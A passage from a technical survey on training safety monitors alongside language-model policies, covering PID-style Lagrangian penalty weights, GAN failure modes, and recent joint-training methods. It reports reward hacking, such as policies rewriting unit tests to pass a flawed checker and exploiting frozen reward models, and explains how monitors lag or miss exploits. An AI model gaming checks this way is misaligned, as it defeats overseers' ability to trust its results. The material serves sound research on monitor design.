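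For a larger monitor, scores are a better measure of tracking error than weights. A developer can pause the policy, train a copy of the monitor on fresh labelled outputs until it stops improving, and compare the copy's scores with the live monitor's. If the two disagree mostly on recent outputs, the live monitor is lagging. The comparison depends on where the copy starts and can't reveal exploits that neither version can represent.

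Adaptive optimisers cause a different problem, because they change the speed ratio during training and can lower it when the monitor has most to learn. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its typical gradient size. Suppose the monitor's learning rate is four times the policy's, and typical gradients are 0.01 for the monitor and 0.1 for the policy. Relative to the raw gradients, the monitor's steps are then 40 times as large as the policy's. If a new exploit raises the monitor's gradients to 1, this ratio falls from 40 to 0.4 once the running estimate has caught up. That takes on the order of 1,000 steps at a common setting.

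Adam's running estimates also update at their own speeds, so a monitor and a policy that both use Adam form a system with more than two timescales. Lamouri and colleagues list AdaGrad, an earlier adaptive optimiser, among the algorithms that have a two-timescale structure even when only one model is learning. A developer can track the actual ratio of the two models' learning speeds by logging how much the monitor's scores and the policy's output probabilities change per update on a fixed set of examples.

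## Adjusting a safety penalty while the policy trains

In the simplest adaptive monitor, a fixed function scores how unsafe the policy's behavior is, and only a single number, the weight on that score, changes during training. The weight rises when the score exceeds a set limit and falls when it doesn't. The policy and the weight are prone to the same cycling as the two networks in a GAN, but this system is simple enough that a small change to the update can stop the cycling.

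### From a budget to a weight

*Constrained reinforcement learning* looks for the policy with the highest average reward J among those whose average cost J_C stays within a limit d. The *Lagrangian method* combines the two into one objective,

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=J(\theta)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\theta)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

which the policy θ tries to raise and the weight λ tries to lower. The gradient step for the weight is just the excess cost times a learning rate K_I:

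$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+K_I\,(J_C-d)\bigr).$$

In each round, the training program runs the policy, averages its cost per episode, updates the weight λ, and then trains the policy on J − λJ_C. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 40 and K_I = 0.01, the weight rises by 0.15. If the cost then falls to 20, the weight drops by 0.05.

L is linear in λ, so the weight has no useful best response. When the policy is above the limit, a larger weight is always better, and when it is below the limit, the best weight is zero. The undamped Dirac-GAN had the same problem.

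### Why the cost keeps crossing the limit

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that this update is what engineers call *integral control*, because the weight is a running sum of past excesses. The sum keeps growing until the cost is back at the limit, so the weight overshoots, as the undamped discriminator did. The cost and the weight oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, and the policy exceeds the limit in every cycle.

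A two-variable model reproduces this. Let e be the excess cost and λ the weight measured from its equilibrium value, and suppose that e′ = −aλ, where a is how strongly the policy responds. If λ = K_I∫e, then

$$e''=-aK_I\,e,$$

which is an oscillation with period 2π/√(aK_I). With a = 1 and K_I = 0.04, the period is about 31 time units and the swings never decay. A faster weight only shortens the period.

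Stooke and colleagues' main remedy is a *proportional* term, which responds to the current excess as well as the accumulated one. With λ = K_P e + K_I∫e, the model becomes

$$e''+aK_P\,e'+aK_I\,e=0.$$

The middle term provides damping. The pair is *critically damped*, meaning it settles as fast as possible without oscillating, when K_P = 2√(K_I/a), which is 0.4 here.

Training usually starts with the penalty weight at zero. The next table shows a case where the equilibrium weight is 1 and the policy has just reached its limit with no penalty applied.

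| Rule for the weight | Peak excess cost | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Integral, K_I = 0.04 | 5.0 | Cycles forever, over the limit half the time |
| Integral, K_I = 0.16 | 2.5 | Cycles forever, twice as fast |
| Proportional, K_P = 0.4 | 2.5 | Stays 2.5 over the limit |
| Both, K_P = 0.4 and K_I = 0.04 | 1.8 | Returns to the limit without crossing it |

The proportional rule alone leaves a permanent excess because its penalty weight falls to zero when the excess does. A damped discriminator had the same defect when the exploit stayed profitable. Adding an integral term removes the permanent excess because that term keeps the weight positive even after the excess is gone. The combination therefore gives damping without permanent exploitation.

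The proportional term doesn't prevent the initial violations. The integral term must still rise from 0 to 1, so the excess must add up to 1/K_I = 25 over the run, whatever K_P is. A developer can reduce that total by raising K_I or by starting the weight near its final value from an earlier run. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the plain update between episodes after deployment and resets the weight to zero for each new deployment. A policy that starts over budget would therefore repeat these violations in every deployment.

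A *derivative* term, K_D e′, responds to how fast the cost is changing, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit. In the model, adding this term with K_D = 1 to the combined rule lowers the peak from 1.84 to 1.61. The term would also resist the later fall in cost, so Stooke and colleagues apply it only when the cost is rising.

The derivative is very sensitive to noise. Suppose the cost rises by 1 per iteration and each estimate of it has a standard error of 10. The difference between successive estimates then has a standard error of 14, while the true change is only 1. The difference between estimates 15 iterations apart has the same standard error, but the true change is 15. Stooke and colleagues used a gap of 15 iterations for this term and smoothed both it and the proportional term with moving averages. Smoothing brings back some delay, about 19 iterations on average for the proportional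 term at their setting.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested these rules in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward by reaching goals and incurs a cost when it touches hazards. The robots ranged from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. The policy learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and took several gradient steps for each update of the weight.

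The plain Lagrangian update oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the environments. In one task with the four-legged robot, the cost oscillated under limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 when K_I = 0.01. Adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillations while the reward stayed high.

In another task with this robot, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. Raising it reduced and eventually eliminated the swings, but also lowered the reward. In a related run with K_I = 0.1, the weight jumped between extremes. With proportional control and K_I = 0.001, it held fairly steady and the policy could keep learning the task. Across the four environments in their main comparison, proportional control reduced total violations at every K_I below about 0.1. Each point was an average of only four runs, but the pattern was consistent.

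They also found that the gains depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing the gains by 10, because the penalty weight then had to be ten times as large. Rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient made training nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales. A developer who replaces a reward model without this rescaling may therefore have to retune the penalty.

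### What later controllers added

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, explain why an ordinary optimiser with momentum can make the oscillation worse. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, is equivalent to a smoothed controller with a negative proportional term, −αβ/(1 − β)², where α is the learning rate and β the momentum. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.9, this term is −0.9. It counteracts damping because it keeps pushing the weight up after the excess has begun to shrink.

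Sohrabi and colleagues tested their own controller on an image classifier that had to keep at most 30% of the connections in each layer. Plain updates removed too many connections in every layer, overshooting the target by 5 to 28 percentage points, and the classifier scored 84.1% on test images. With the controller, every layer ended within about 2 points of the target and accuracy was 86.2%. So overshooting on the safe side also hurts performance, and for a language model it would probably mean unnecessary refusals. In a fairness task with noisy constraint measurements, the proportional term made the weights unstable until the researchers averaged the signal heavily.

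Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, connected the proportional term to a much older technique, which adds a penalty of (c/2)e² to the policy's loss. The gradient of that penalty is c·e times the gradient of the cost, so the penalty acts like a temporary extra weight of c·e on the cost. They use this equivalence to prove that the proportional-integral rule converges to any well-behaved local solution if it starts nearby. The equivalence holds only if the policy takes one gradient step per weight update, which most reinforcement learning systems, including Stooke and colleagues', don't do. When the policy takes several steps per update, they recommend using the quadratic penalty directly. They also show that too large a proportional gain makes the problem ill-conditioned, so training may need much smaller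 steps.

If the limit is tight and the initial policy unsafe, the running sum can grow very large before the policy has time to respond. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average of recent excesses. This limits the build-up, but the average falls to zero when the excess does, so in the model above it would bring back the permanent violation that occurs under the purely proportional rule.

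The gains can be hard to choose. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate the forces that push the cost up and adjust the penalty weight to cancel them. They also start with a loose limit, near the policy's current cost, and smoothly tighten it to the final limit. The next table gives the share of training during which PPO exceeded the final limit in two simulated driving tasks, averaged over five runs.

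| Rule for the weight | CarPush | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Integral only | 68% | 81% |
| Proportional, integral and derivative | 62% | 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues' controller | 42% | 47% |

The standard deviations ranged from 11 to 25 percentage points, so the three-term rule's small advantage over the plain one is uncertain. In a separate test on RacecarGoal, removing the gradual tightening raised the new controller's violation rate from 33% to 65%. With a fixed limit, its formula has the same three terms as Stooke and colleagues', and the rest of its advantage may come from better-chosen gains. The gradually tightening budget is probably the easier part for a developer to copy.

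Tuning is even harder when there are several limits at once. *LOCU* (2026) tested a range of gains on a task with coupled constraints and found that only a narrow band around K_I = 0.001 kept the costs fairly steady at their limits.

### Which side should be slow

Convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning usually assume that the penalty weight changes more slowly than the policy. The two-timescale theorem requires the faster learner to have a single best response to the slower one, which the policy may have but the weight does not.

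A weight that adjusts slowly avoids oscillation if the policy has some damping of its own, for example because each further increase in cost brings less reward. Adding this damping to the model as a term −pe gives e′ = −aλ − pe. With a = p = 1, the plain integral rule no longer oscillates if K_I is at most 0.25. But a slower weight also takes longer to correct violations. Lowering K_I from 0.04 to 0.001 increases the time the excess takes to fall by 63% from about 24 time units to about 1,000, and increases the total excess from 25 to 1,000.

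Stooke and colleagues also object to the proofs' requirement that the penalty weight change slowly, because the policy may break its limit many times before the penalty takes full effect. Their proportional term lets the weight respond quickly while the running sum still changes slowly. They hoped control theory would relax this requirement, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien's result partly does so for single-step updates.

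Some systems adjust the penalty weight faster than the policy learns. In a small language-model experiment, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the weight in an inner loop before each policy step and caps it at a maximum. With the cap, the weight's best response to a policy is the maximum if the policy is above the limit and zero if it is below. If the inner loop ran to convergence, the penalty would switch abruptly between fully on and fully off, much as it did in Stooke and colleagues' fastest runs.

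The weight's effective speed also depends on the scale of the cost and on a. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) used learning rates of 0.00001 for the weight and 0.0003 for the neural networks, a nominal speed ratio of 1/30, and still found the results sensitive to the weight's learning rate.

### Safety weights for language models

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models. They trained a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate *cost model* on judgements of harm, then adjusted the weight on the cost while PPO trained the policy. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round also included new data and retrained reward and cost models, and the later rounds added new attack prompts, so the drop can't be attributed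 to the adaptive weight alone. A more direct test compared the adaptive weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Training with the extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, improved both less than the adaptive weight did.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also handle images, updates the logarithm of the weight:

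$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C,$$

where J_C is now a moving average of the cost relative to the limit. For small steps, the weight changes by about αλ²J_C. The same excess therefore moves a weight of 0.1 only a hundredth as far as a weight of 1. If the weight has fallen during a long period of good behaviour, it will respond very slowly to a new exploit.

Short runs may end before any oscillation appears. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the penalty weight rose while the cost was over its threshold and then fell, as intended, but this training stage lasted only 20 steps.

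*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives convergence guarantees for the last version of the policy, not just for the average over training. In this method, the policy and the penalty weight each take a provisional step, and then each takes its real step in response to the other's provisional setting. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the last version converges to the solution if the method can adjust the probability of every response directly. For a neural network, it converges to a neighbourhood of the solution whose size depends on the estimation error and on what the network can represent. The method is close to proportional control, since Sohrabi and colleagues show that this kind of "optimistic" update, applied to the penalty weight alone, is a proportional-integral rule with equal gains.

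Another option is to stop training the policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and favours responses whose reward minus weighted cost is high. A formula gives the ideal adjusted policy for any weight, so the weight can be found by minimising over one variable, and there is no feedback loop.

### What the weight can't correct

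Every rule in this section controls the measured cost. Integral control drives that measurement to the limit, so if the cost model underestimates harm by a constant amount, the true cost settles above the limit by the same amount. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model classified 85.83% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. If the policy finds a kind of harmful response that the cost model misses, the measured cost falls, which lowers the penalty weight in turn and weakens the penalty on harms the cost model does detect.

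An average can hide harm even when every score is right. Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint for every response, then relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce the stricter version. Their cost model gives harmless responses negative scores. Ninety-nine responses at −1 and one at +50 average −0.49. This meets a limit of zero, so the penalty weight would fall despite the one very harmful response. Setting negative scores to zero before averaging would stop harmless responses from offsetting harmful ones, but with a limit above zero, the average could still meet the limit despite a rare severe failure.

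*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in simulated control tasks where the policy chose how long to wait between actions. The penalty weight responded to the average rate of predicted violations, with a budget of 1%. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the best version of the policy had almost no serious violations, but the final version often ended its episodes early, and the average rate did not reflect this.

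## Recognising the failures known from GANs

The penalty weight in the last section was a single number. When the monitor is a neural network, the monitor and policy can fail in more ways. Most of the evidence about these failures comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the most studied case of a judge and a producer that learn together.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator to turn random noise into images and a discriminator to output D, the probability that an image is real. The discriminator raises log D on real images and log(1 − D) on generated ones, while the generator tries to lower log(1 − D). If p_real and p_gen are the probability densities of real and generated images, the discriminator's best response is

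$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}.$$

Once the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, D\* is ½ everywhere and the discriminator can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training reaches this point if the discriminator always reaches its best response and the generator can adjust the probability of every image directly. Real generators adjust network weights instead, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual conditions for global convergence then do not hold.

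### A discriminator that is too accurate

Let a be the discriminator's log-odds that an image is real, so that D = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The two losses a generator might use have slopes

$$\frac{d}{da}\log(1-D)=-D,\qquad \frac{d}{da}\log D=1-D.$$

The generator's gradient is this slope times the effect of its weights on a. When the discriminator confidently rejects an image, D is close to 0, so the first slope almost vanishes just when the generator has most to learn. At a = −10, its size is only 0.000045. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise log D instead. This has the same fixed point, but its slope at a = −10 is 0.99995. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) reports that their published experiments already used this version.

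This solves only half the problem, because a itself may hardly change near the generator's outputs. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove that when real and generated images occupy thin regions that barely overlap, some perfect discriminator is flat around almost every image. They also froze a generator at three stages of training and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch each time. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy within 50 iterations, even when the images looked good. With the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 iterations. With the log D loss, the gradient grew and became noisier, and the resulting updates made the images worse.

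In a training log, the discriminator's loss falls to nearly zero while the generator stalls or its gradients become erratic. Gradient penalties help, and so does adding noise to real and generated images so that their distributions overlap. *One-sided label smoothing* discourages extreme confidence by lowering the discriminator's target for real images from 1 to about 0.9.

Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) advises against deliberately weakening the discriminator, since only an optimal one estimates the ratio of real to generated images correctly. But it reports that extra discriminator steps usually bring no clear improvement, so a small tracking error doesn't guarantee a useful training signal.

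Reinforcement learning on a language model doesn't normally pass gradients through the monitor, but it can run into a similar problem. If the reward is D, replies with log-odds of −10 and −8 get rewards of about 0.00005 and 0.0003, so the policy barely learns that the second is better. Using the log-odds as the reward preserves the difference. Rescaling rewards within each batch also preserves it, but magnifies noise when all the replies are about equally bad.

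### A discriminator that is too weak

The other half of the dilemma described in *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) is that a poor discriminator gives the generator inaccurate feedback. In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) looked for this by adding more and more noise to a real image and plotting the discriminator's score along the resulting line of images. The score should peak at the clean image. It did for many images when a standard convolutional discriminator was trained on faces. On CIFAR-10, the score rose almost steadily along the line at one stage of training and fell almost steadily at another, and the generated images kept changing.

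Thanh-Tung and Tran blame a lack of capacity and point out that larger discriminators do much better. They also improved results by giving real images ten times the weight in the discriminator's loss. The Inception Score (a rough measure of quality and variety, where higher is better), averaged over ten runs, rose from 2.05 to 3.38, and its standard deviation fell from 0.91 to 0.08.

A weak discriminator can be mistaken for success, because a perfect generator would also bring accuracy near 50%. Training a stronger discriminator on the same outputs isn't enough to tell the two apart, since Arjovsky and Bottou's new discriminators could separate even good images from real ones. A developer also has to find out which differences the stronger discriminator uses and whether they matter. The noise test may be easier to adapt to a safety monitor. A developer could take an acceptable reply, make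 it more harmful in small steps, and check that the score worsens at each step.

### Mode collapse

In *mode collapse*, the generator produces only a few of the kinds of output in the data. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. In partial collapse, the generator might produce many pictures of the same dog.

It traces the problem to which network responds to the other. If the discriminator responds to the generator, the generator has to match the full variety of the data, because the discriminator will mark down anything the generator overproduces. If the generator responds to a fixed discriminator, it does best by producing the single highest-scoring image every time. Ordinary gradient training often behaves like the second case. A low speed ratio should make this worse, because the policy then becomes the one responding to the monitor. Goodfellow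 and colleagues had already warned in 2014 against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

The choice of loss may contribute to collapse. Arjovsky and Bottou show that with an optimal discriminator, the log D loss heavily penalises unrealistic images but hardly penalises missing kinds of image. According to the tutorial, this is probably not the main cause, because GANs whose losses do penalise missing kinds also collapse.

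Each output can look fine alone, so collapse is visible only across a batch. One remedy lets the discriminator compare each image with others in its batch. Another, called *unrolling*, calculates how the discriminator would change over its next few steps and includes this in the generator's gradient. The result is similar to the leader's total gradient in the section on speed ratios. Unrolling ten steps or fewer noticeably reduced collapse in small experiments.

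A GAN can also train stably and still miss much of the data. In Huang and colleagues' test on stacked digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations, a standard GAN with both gradient penalties trained stably but produced only 693 of them. When each generated image was scored relative to a real one, the GAN produced all 1,000.

### Cycling between modes and forgetting

A collapsed generator rarely keeps producing the same kind of output. The discriminator learns to reject that output, the generator switches to another kind, and eventually it returns to the first. Thanh-Tung and Tran trained a GAN with equal, constant learning rates on eight clusters of points arranged in a circle, and the generated points moved around the circle indefinitely. The eigenvalue test only covers behaviour near an equilibrium, so it cannot rule out this cycling.

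The generator can return to an old cluster only if the discriminator no longer rejects it. In the same experiment, the discriminator at iteration 3,500 classed generated points from iteration 3,000 as real. Liang, Li and colleagues tested this *catastrophic forgetting* directly in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018). They saved sets of 70,000 generated digits at intervals during a GAN's training, then trained one new discriminator on the sets in sequence. Each time it learned a new set, its accuracy on the previous one dropped steeply.

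A GAN can oscillate even when its discriminator has enough capacity to prevent it. Thanh-Tung and Tran gave the Dirac-GAN's discriminator a hidden layer so it could represent a peak at the real data. When they trained it only on the current output, it still learned a slope in one direction, from low scores on the generator's side to high scores on the other. When they added one old output to its training data, it formed the peak and the oscillation nearly stopped.

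Replaying old outputs is the most direct remedy. Some systems fill half of each generated batch with them, though this halves the data on current behaviour. Liang and colleagues instead adapted *elastic weight consolidation*, which adds the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\psi_i-\psi_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

to the discriminator's loss. Here ψᵢ is one of its weights and Fᵢ estimates how much its earlier performance depended on that weight. On the eight clusters, this raised the Inception Score from 2.84 to 7.67, compared with 7.87 for real data. Pulling all weights equally towards their past averages gave 7.31.

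The benefit was smaller for GANs that already had some damping. On CIFAR-10, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, where lower is better) improved from 41.4 to 34.8 for DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, but only from 30.2 to 29.7 for a GAN with the WGAN-GP penalty. Protecting old weights slows new learning and can preserve a poor early discriminator, so Liang and colleagues gradually discount older stages.

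A developer can detect forgetting by saving labelled policy outputs every few hundred steps and rescoring them with each new version of the monitor, because accuracy on the policy's current outputs won't reveal it.

### The two time-scale update rule

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proposed separate learning rates for the discriminator and the generator. It argued that a slow generator gives the discriminator time to learn new patterns before the generator changes further.

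Their convergence proof applies Borkar's two-timescale theorem with the discriminator as the fast side, but it assumes only that each side reaches its target from starting points in some region around it, rather than from every starting point. The theorem's smoothness condition excludes networks with ReLU, a very common activation function. A separate result covers Adam under further assumptions, including that the typical gradient size stays constant.

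The next table gives their best FIDs. LSUN is a collection of bedroom photographs, and τ is the ratio of the discriminator's learning rate to the generator's.

| GAN and images | τ with separate rates | FID, separate rates | FID, equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA | 0.02 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, LSUN | 0.1 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
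| WGAN-GP, LSUN | 3 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Separate learning rates did better every time, and all the equal-rate DCGAN runs on CelebA and LSUN eventually diverged. But in the DCGAN runs with separate rates, the generator's rate was 5 to 50 times the discriminator's. Heusel and colleagues reply that the learning rate alone doesn't determine how much the generator disturbs the discriminator. Even in the WGAN-GP runs, the discriminator became slower relative to the generator. It took five steps per generator step in the equal-rate version but only one in the new version, so the ratio fell from 5 to 3 by the cumulative measure from the first section. These results support tuning the two rates separately, but provide little evidence about whether the monitor should be faster.

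The rule made no difference for BEGAN, a GAN that already adjusts the balance between the two sides' losses.

The convergence claim is also weaker than the title suggests. It holds only if training comes close enough to a suitable equilibrium, which the proof does not ensure. Huang and colleagues, whose own theorem is also local, call a starting point near equilibrium "highly unlikely early in training". Convergence does not ensure a good result either. Thanh-Tung and Tran cite an earlier demonstration in which the rule led a GAN to a collapsed equilibrium.

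The point that training converges to may not even be a Nash equilibrium. In the quadratic game from the section on speed ratios, the point (0, 0) attracts both sides in the way that Heusel and colleagues require, but it is only a Stackelberg equilibrium.

### Why averaging weights can help

Many GAN developers release a running average of the generator's weights instead of the latest version. The theoretical case comes from *convex–concave games*, in which one side lowers a cost f(x, y) that is convex in its setting x, and the other raises the same quantity, which is concave in its setting y. Suppose both follow their gradients at equal speed in continuous time. For any fixed alternatives u and v, convexity and concavity give

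$$f(x_t,v)-f(u,y_t)\le-\frac12\,\frac{d}{dt}\Bigl(\|x_t-u\|^2+\|y_t-v\|^2\Bigr).$$

Averaging over a run of length T then gives

$$f(\bar x,v)-f(u,\bar y)\le\frac{R^2}{2T},$$

where x̄ and ȳ are the average settings and R is the initial distance from (u, v). The left side is the total that the two sides could gain by switching from x̄ and ȳ to u and v. It shrinks towards zero or below as T grows, so the averages approach an equilibrium even if the current settings circle it forever. In the linearised Dirac-GAN with c = 0.5, if θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0, the average of θ is within 2/T of zero after T units of time.

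Most developers use an exponential moving average, which gradually discounts old weights. In the same example, an average that moves 5% of the way to the current policy per unit of time still goes in a circle, about a tenth the size of the original.

The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, whose losses aren't convex in their weights. Averaging the weights of a policy that alternates between two exploits could produce a third kind of behaviour, so developers should test the averaged policy itself before releasing it.

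Averaging helps even less when the current policy is in use, as with an agent that learns while serving customers. If an exploit's share of outputs swings between 0 and 20%, the average may be 10%, but at the peak 20% of the outputs customers receive still use the exploit. The current policy also keeps producing the monitor's training data, so keeping a separate averaged copy doesn't stop the cycle.

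### Which tricks a modern GAN still needs

Huang and colleagues removed most of the many stabilising tricks from StyleGAN2, a popular image generator, before building a simpler model. They compared the versions on face images early in training, after the discriminator had seen five million real images.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with all its tricks | 7.52 |
| Tricks removed | 12.46 |
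| New loss with both gradient penalties | 11.65 |
| Modern network architecture as well | 7.05 |

The new loss accounted for only about 15% of the improvement from 12.46 to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue that the loss also made training stable enough to modernise the networks. After full training with tuned settings, their model reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It no longer needed features such as a measure of variety within each batch or StyleGAN2's injected noise.

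The final model still used some older precautions, including weight averaging and, on most datasets, randomly altered training images. Huang and colleagues also report that training often fails if it lacks a convergent, penalised loss, uses a high learning rate and momentum, or includes normalisation layers (which rescale a network's internal signals). They avoid momentum, whereas Thanh-Tung and Tran favour it as a simple form of memory.

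The learning rate and penalty weight start high and fall during an initial "burn-in" phase. For the face images, the penalty weight fell from 150 to 15. A safety monitor might benefit from the same schedule, since heavy damping is most useful far from equilibrium but allows some exploitation to persist if it is never reduced.

The published settings include only one learning rate, with no separate value for the discriminator. Strong damping may therefore make the two time-scale rule unnecessary, at least for image generators.

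### What carries over to safety monitors

A GAN's training program generates the fake images itself, so it can label every image automatically, immediately and without error. A safety monitor depends on people or other models to judge what is acceptable, and their judgements can be wrong.

The analysis of label smoothing in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* gives the effect of labelling mistakes. Suppose labellers mistakenly approve a share β of some kind of harmful output, and no acceptable output resembles it. The monitor's best response is then to give that kind a score of β. If labellers miss 2% of crude violations and 20% of subtle ones, a monitor with no tracking error scores the subtle ones ten times as high. This gives the policy a reason to switch to subtle violations, and a faster monitor would only learn the labellers' mistake sooner.

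Labels can also arrive late. Replay is less reliable than in GANs because a generated image is always fake, while an old safety label may be wrong after the rules change. Developers therefore need to relabel their stored outputs when that happens.

Weak discrimination and forgetting probably carry over most directly, because they can affect any classifier whose training data keep changing. An overly accurate monitor is a problem mainly when the policy trains on its score, since developers want high accuracy after release.

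A policy that refuses every request has undergone a form of mode collapse, but a monitor that checks only for harm would give it a perfect score, so developers need a separate measure of usefulness. A GAN's discriminator ideally ends up doing no better than chance, whereas a safety monitor must still recognise harmful outputs after the policy has stopped producing them. If the monitor trains only on the policy's recent outputs, its training data will eventually contain almost no harmful examples, and it may lose the ability to recognise them.

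## Scheduling updates when a monitor is trained alongside a language model

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used similar procedures to train a monitor and a language model in the same run. They usually trained the monitor for a while before the language model started to change, then set how often the monitor updated. Some paused the monitor's updates when it got too far ahead of the language model. Many also mixed old outputs into the monitor's training data, limited the size of its reward, and controlled which parts of an output it read.

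### A complete procedure

Damani and colleagues use nearly all of these steps in a method they call VARL. The monitor is a discriminator made from a copy of the policy's starting model, with a classification layer on top. It learns to tell the policy's outputs from demonstrations written by people or by another model. A separate checker, such as a set of unit tests, passes or fails each output. The policy's reward is

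$$R = V\cdot D,$$

where V is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration.

For the first 20 steps, only the discriminator trains. After that, the policy updates at every step, but the discriminator updates only if its accuracy on the newest outputs is below 80%. It trains only on outputs that passed the checker, because its score does not affect the reward for outputs that failed. Half of these training outputs come from recent steps, and half are sampled at random from all steps since training began. The two learning rates are equal, so the speed ratio is 1 while the discriminator is updating and 0 while it is paused.

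The main safety test was an arithmetic task with a flawed checker. The policy had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, write the answer as a program, and return a test file unchanged. The checker ran whatever test file the policy returned, so the policy could pass by rewriting the tests. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with a correct checker, and the policy hacked the tests about 1% of the time. Damani and colleagues also trained three policies with the flawed checker and no discriminator, two of them with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. All three hacked the tests more than 96% of the time. The penalty works token by token, and a hacked answer can share most of its tokens with a legitimate one.

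The brief period of hacking described in the first section happened in this task, around step 30. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacked answers became common, the discriminator learned to recognise them as the policy's outputs, and the reward for hacking fell. Training only on passing outputs should have helped, because hacked answers pass the flawed checker and so reach the discriminator.

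The final rate of hacked answers is lower than the discriminator's objective alone would explain. About 10% of the demonstrations in this task were hacked. If only 1% of the policy's outputs are hacked, the optimal discriminator for that policy would score a hacked answer at about 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 0.9, which would encourage the policy to produce more of them. The stored outputs from the outbreak of hacking may have kept the score low, or the policy may have produced too few hacked answers to learn from.

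VARL also did well on tasks without an obvious exploit. In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% while the edits stayed about as small as human ones. In story writing, the policy's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%.

### Updating the monitor or freezing it

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a frozen monitor with an updated one while training a small language model on mathematics problems. The monitor was a reward model that compares each answer with a reference answer. With the reward model frozen, accuracy on a standard test fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the average reward jumped to nearly 1. The reported accuracy for this policy on the same test is 29.7%, compared with 54.6% before training. When the reward model was updated at every policy step, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%.

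Each update to the reward model uses a pair of answers to the same problem. A rule-based checker picks a correct answer from the policy's current outputs. It misses 37% of correct answers, but 96% of the answers it accepts are correct. Another language model then rewrites the answer so that it reaches a wrong result, and the reward model learns to score the original higher.

Every wrong answer is a rewritten correct one, so the policy's own exploits never appear among the wrong answers. The updates may therefore have worked without teaching the reward model to recognise any particular exploit. Hong and colleagues also tracked the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark. It stayed close to 89.7% throughout the joint run, and the frozen model had scored 89.4%, so a developer could not have told the hacked monitor from the sound one by this number alone.

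The joint method did only slightly better than the rule-based checker alone, which reached 57.55%. A developer who has a reliable rule may not need a learned monitor.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate the larger GPT-5-Chat using only its text. The policy began to exploit a frozen discriminator after about 300 steps, writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens. Training was stable over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept updating.

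Some drift may still have remained. On the main test, replies from a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 414 tokens, compared with 345 before training and 329 for GPT-5-Chat. Chi and colleagues also chose which version of each policy to evaluate partly by whether its replies were an acceptable length.

### Warming up both sides

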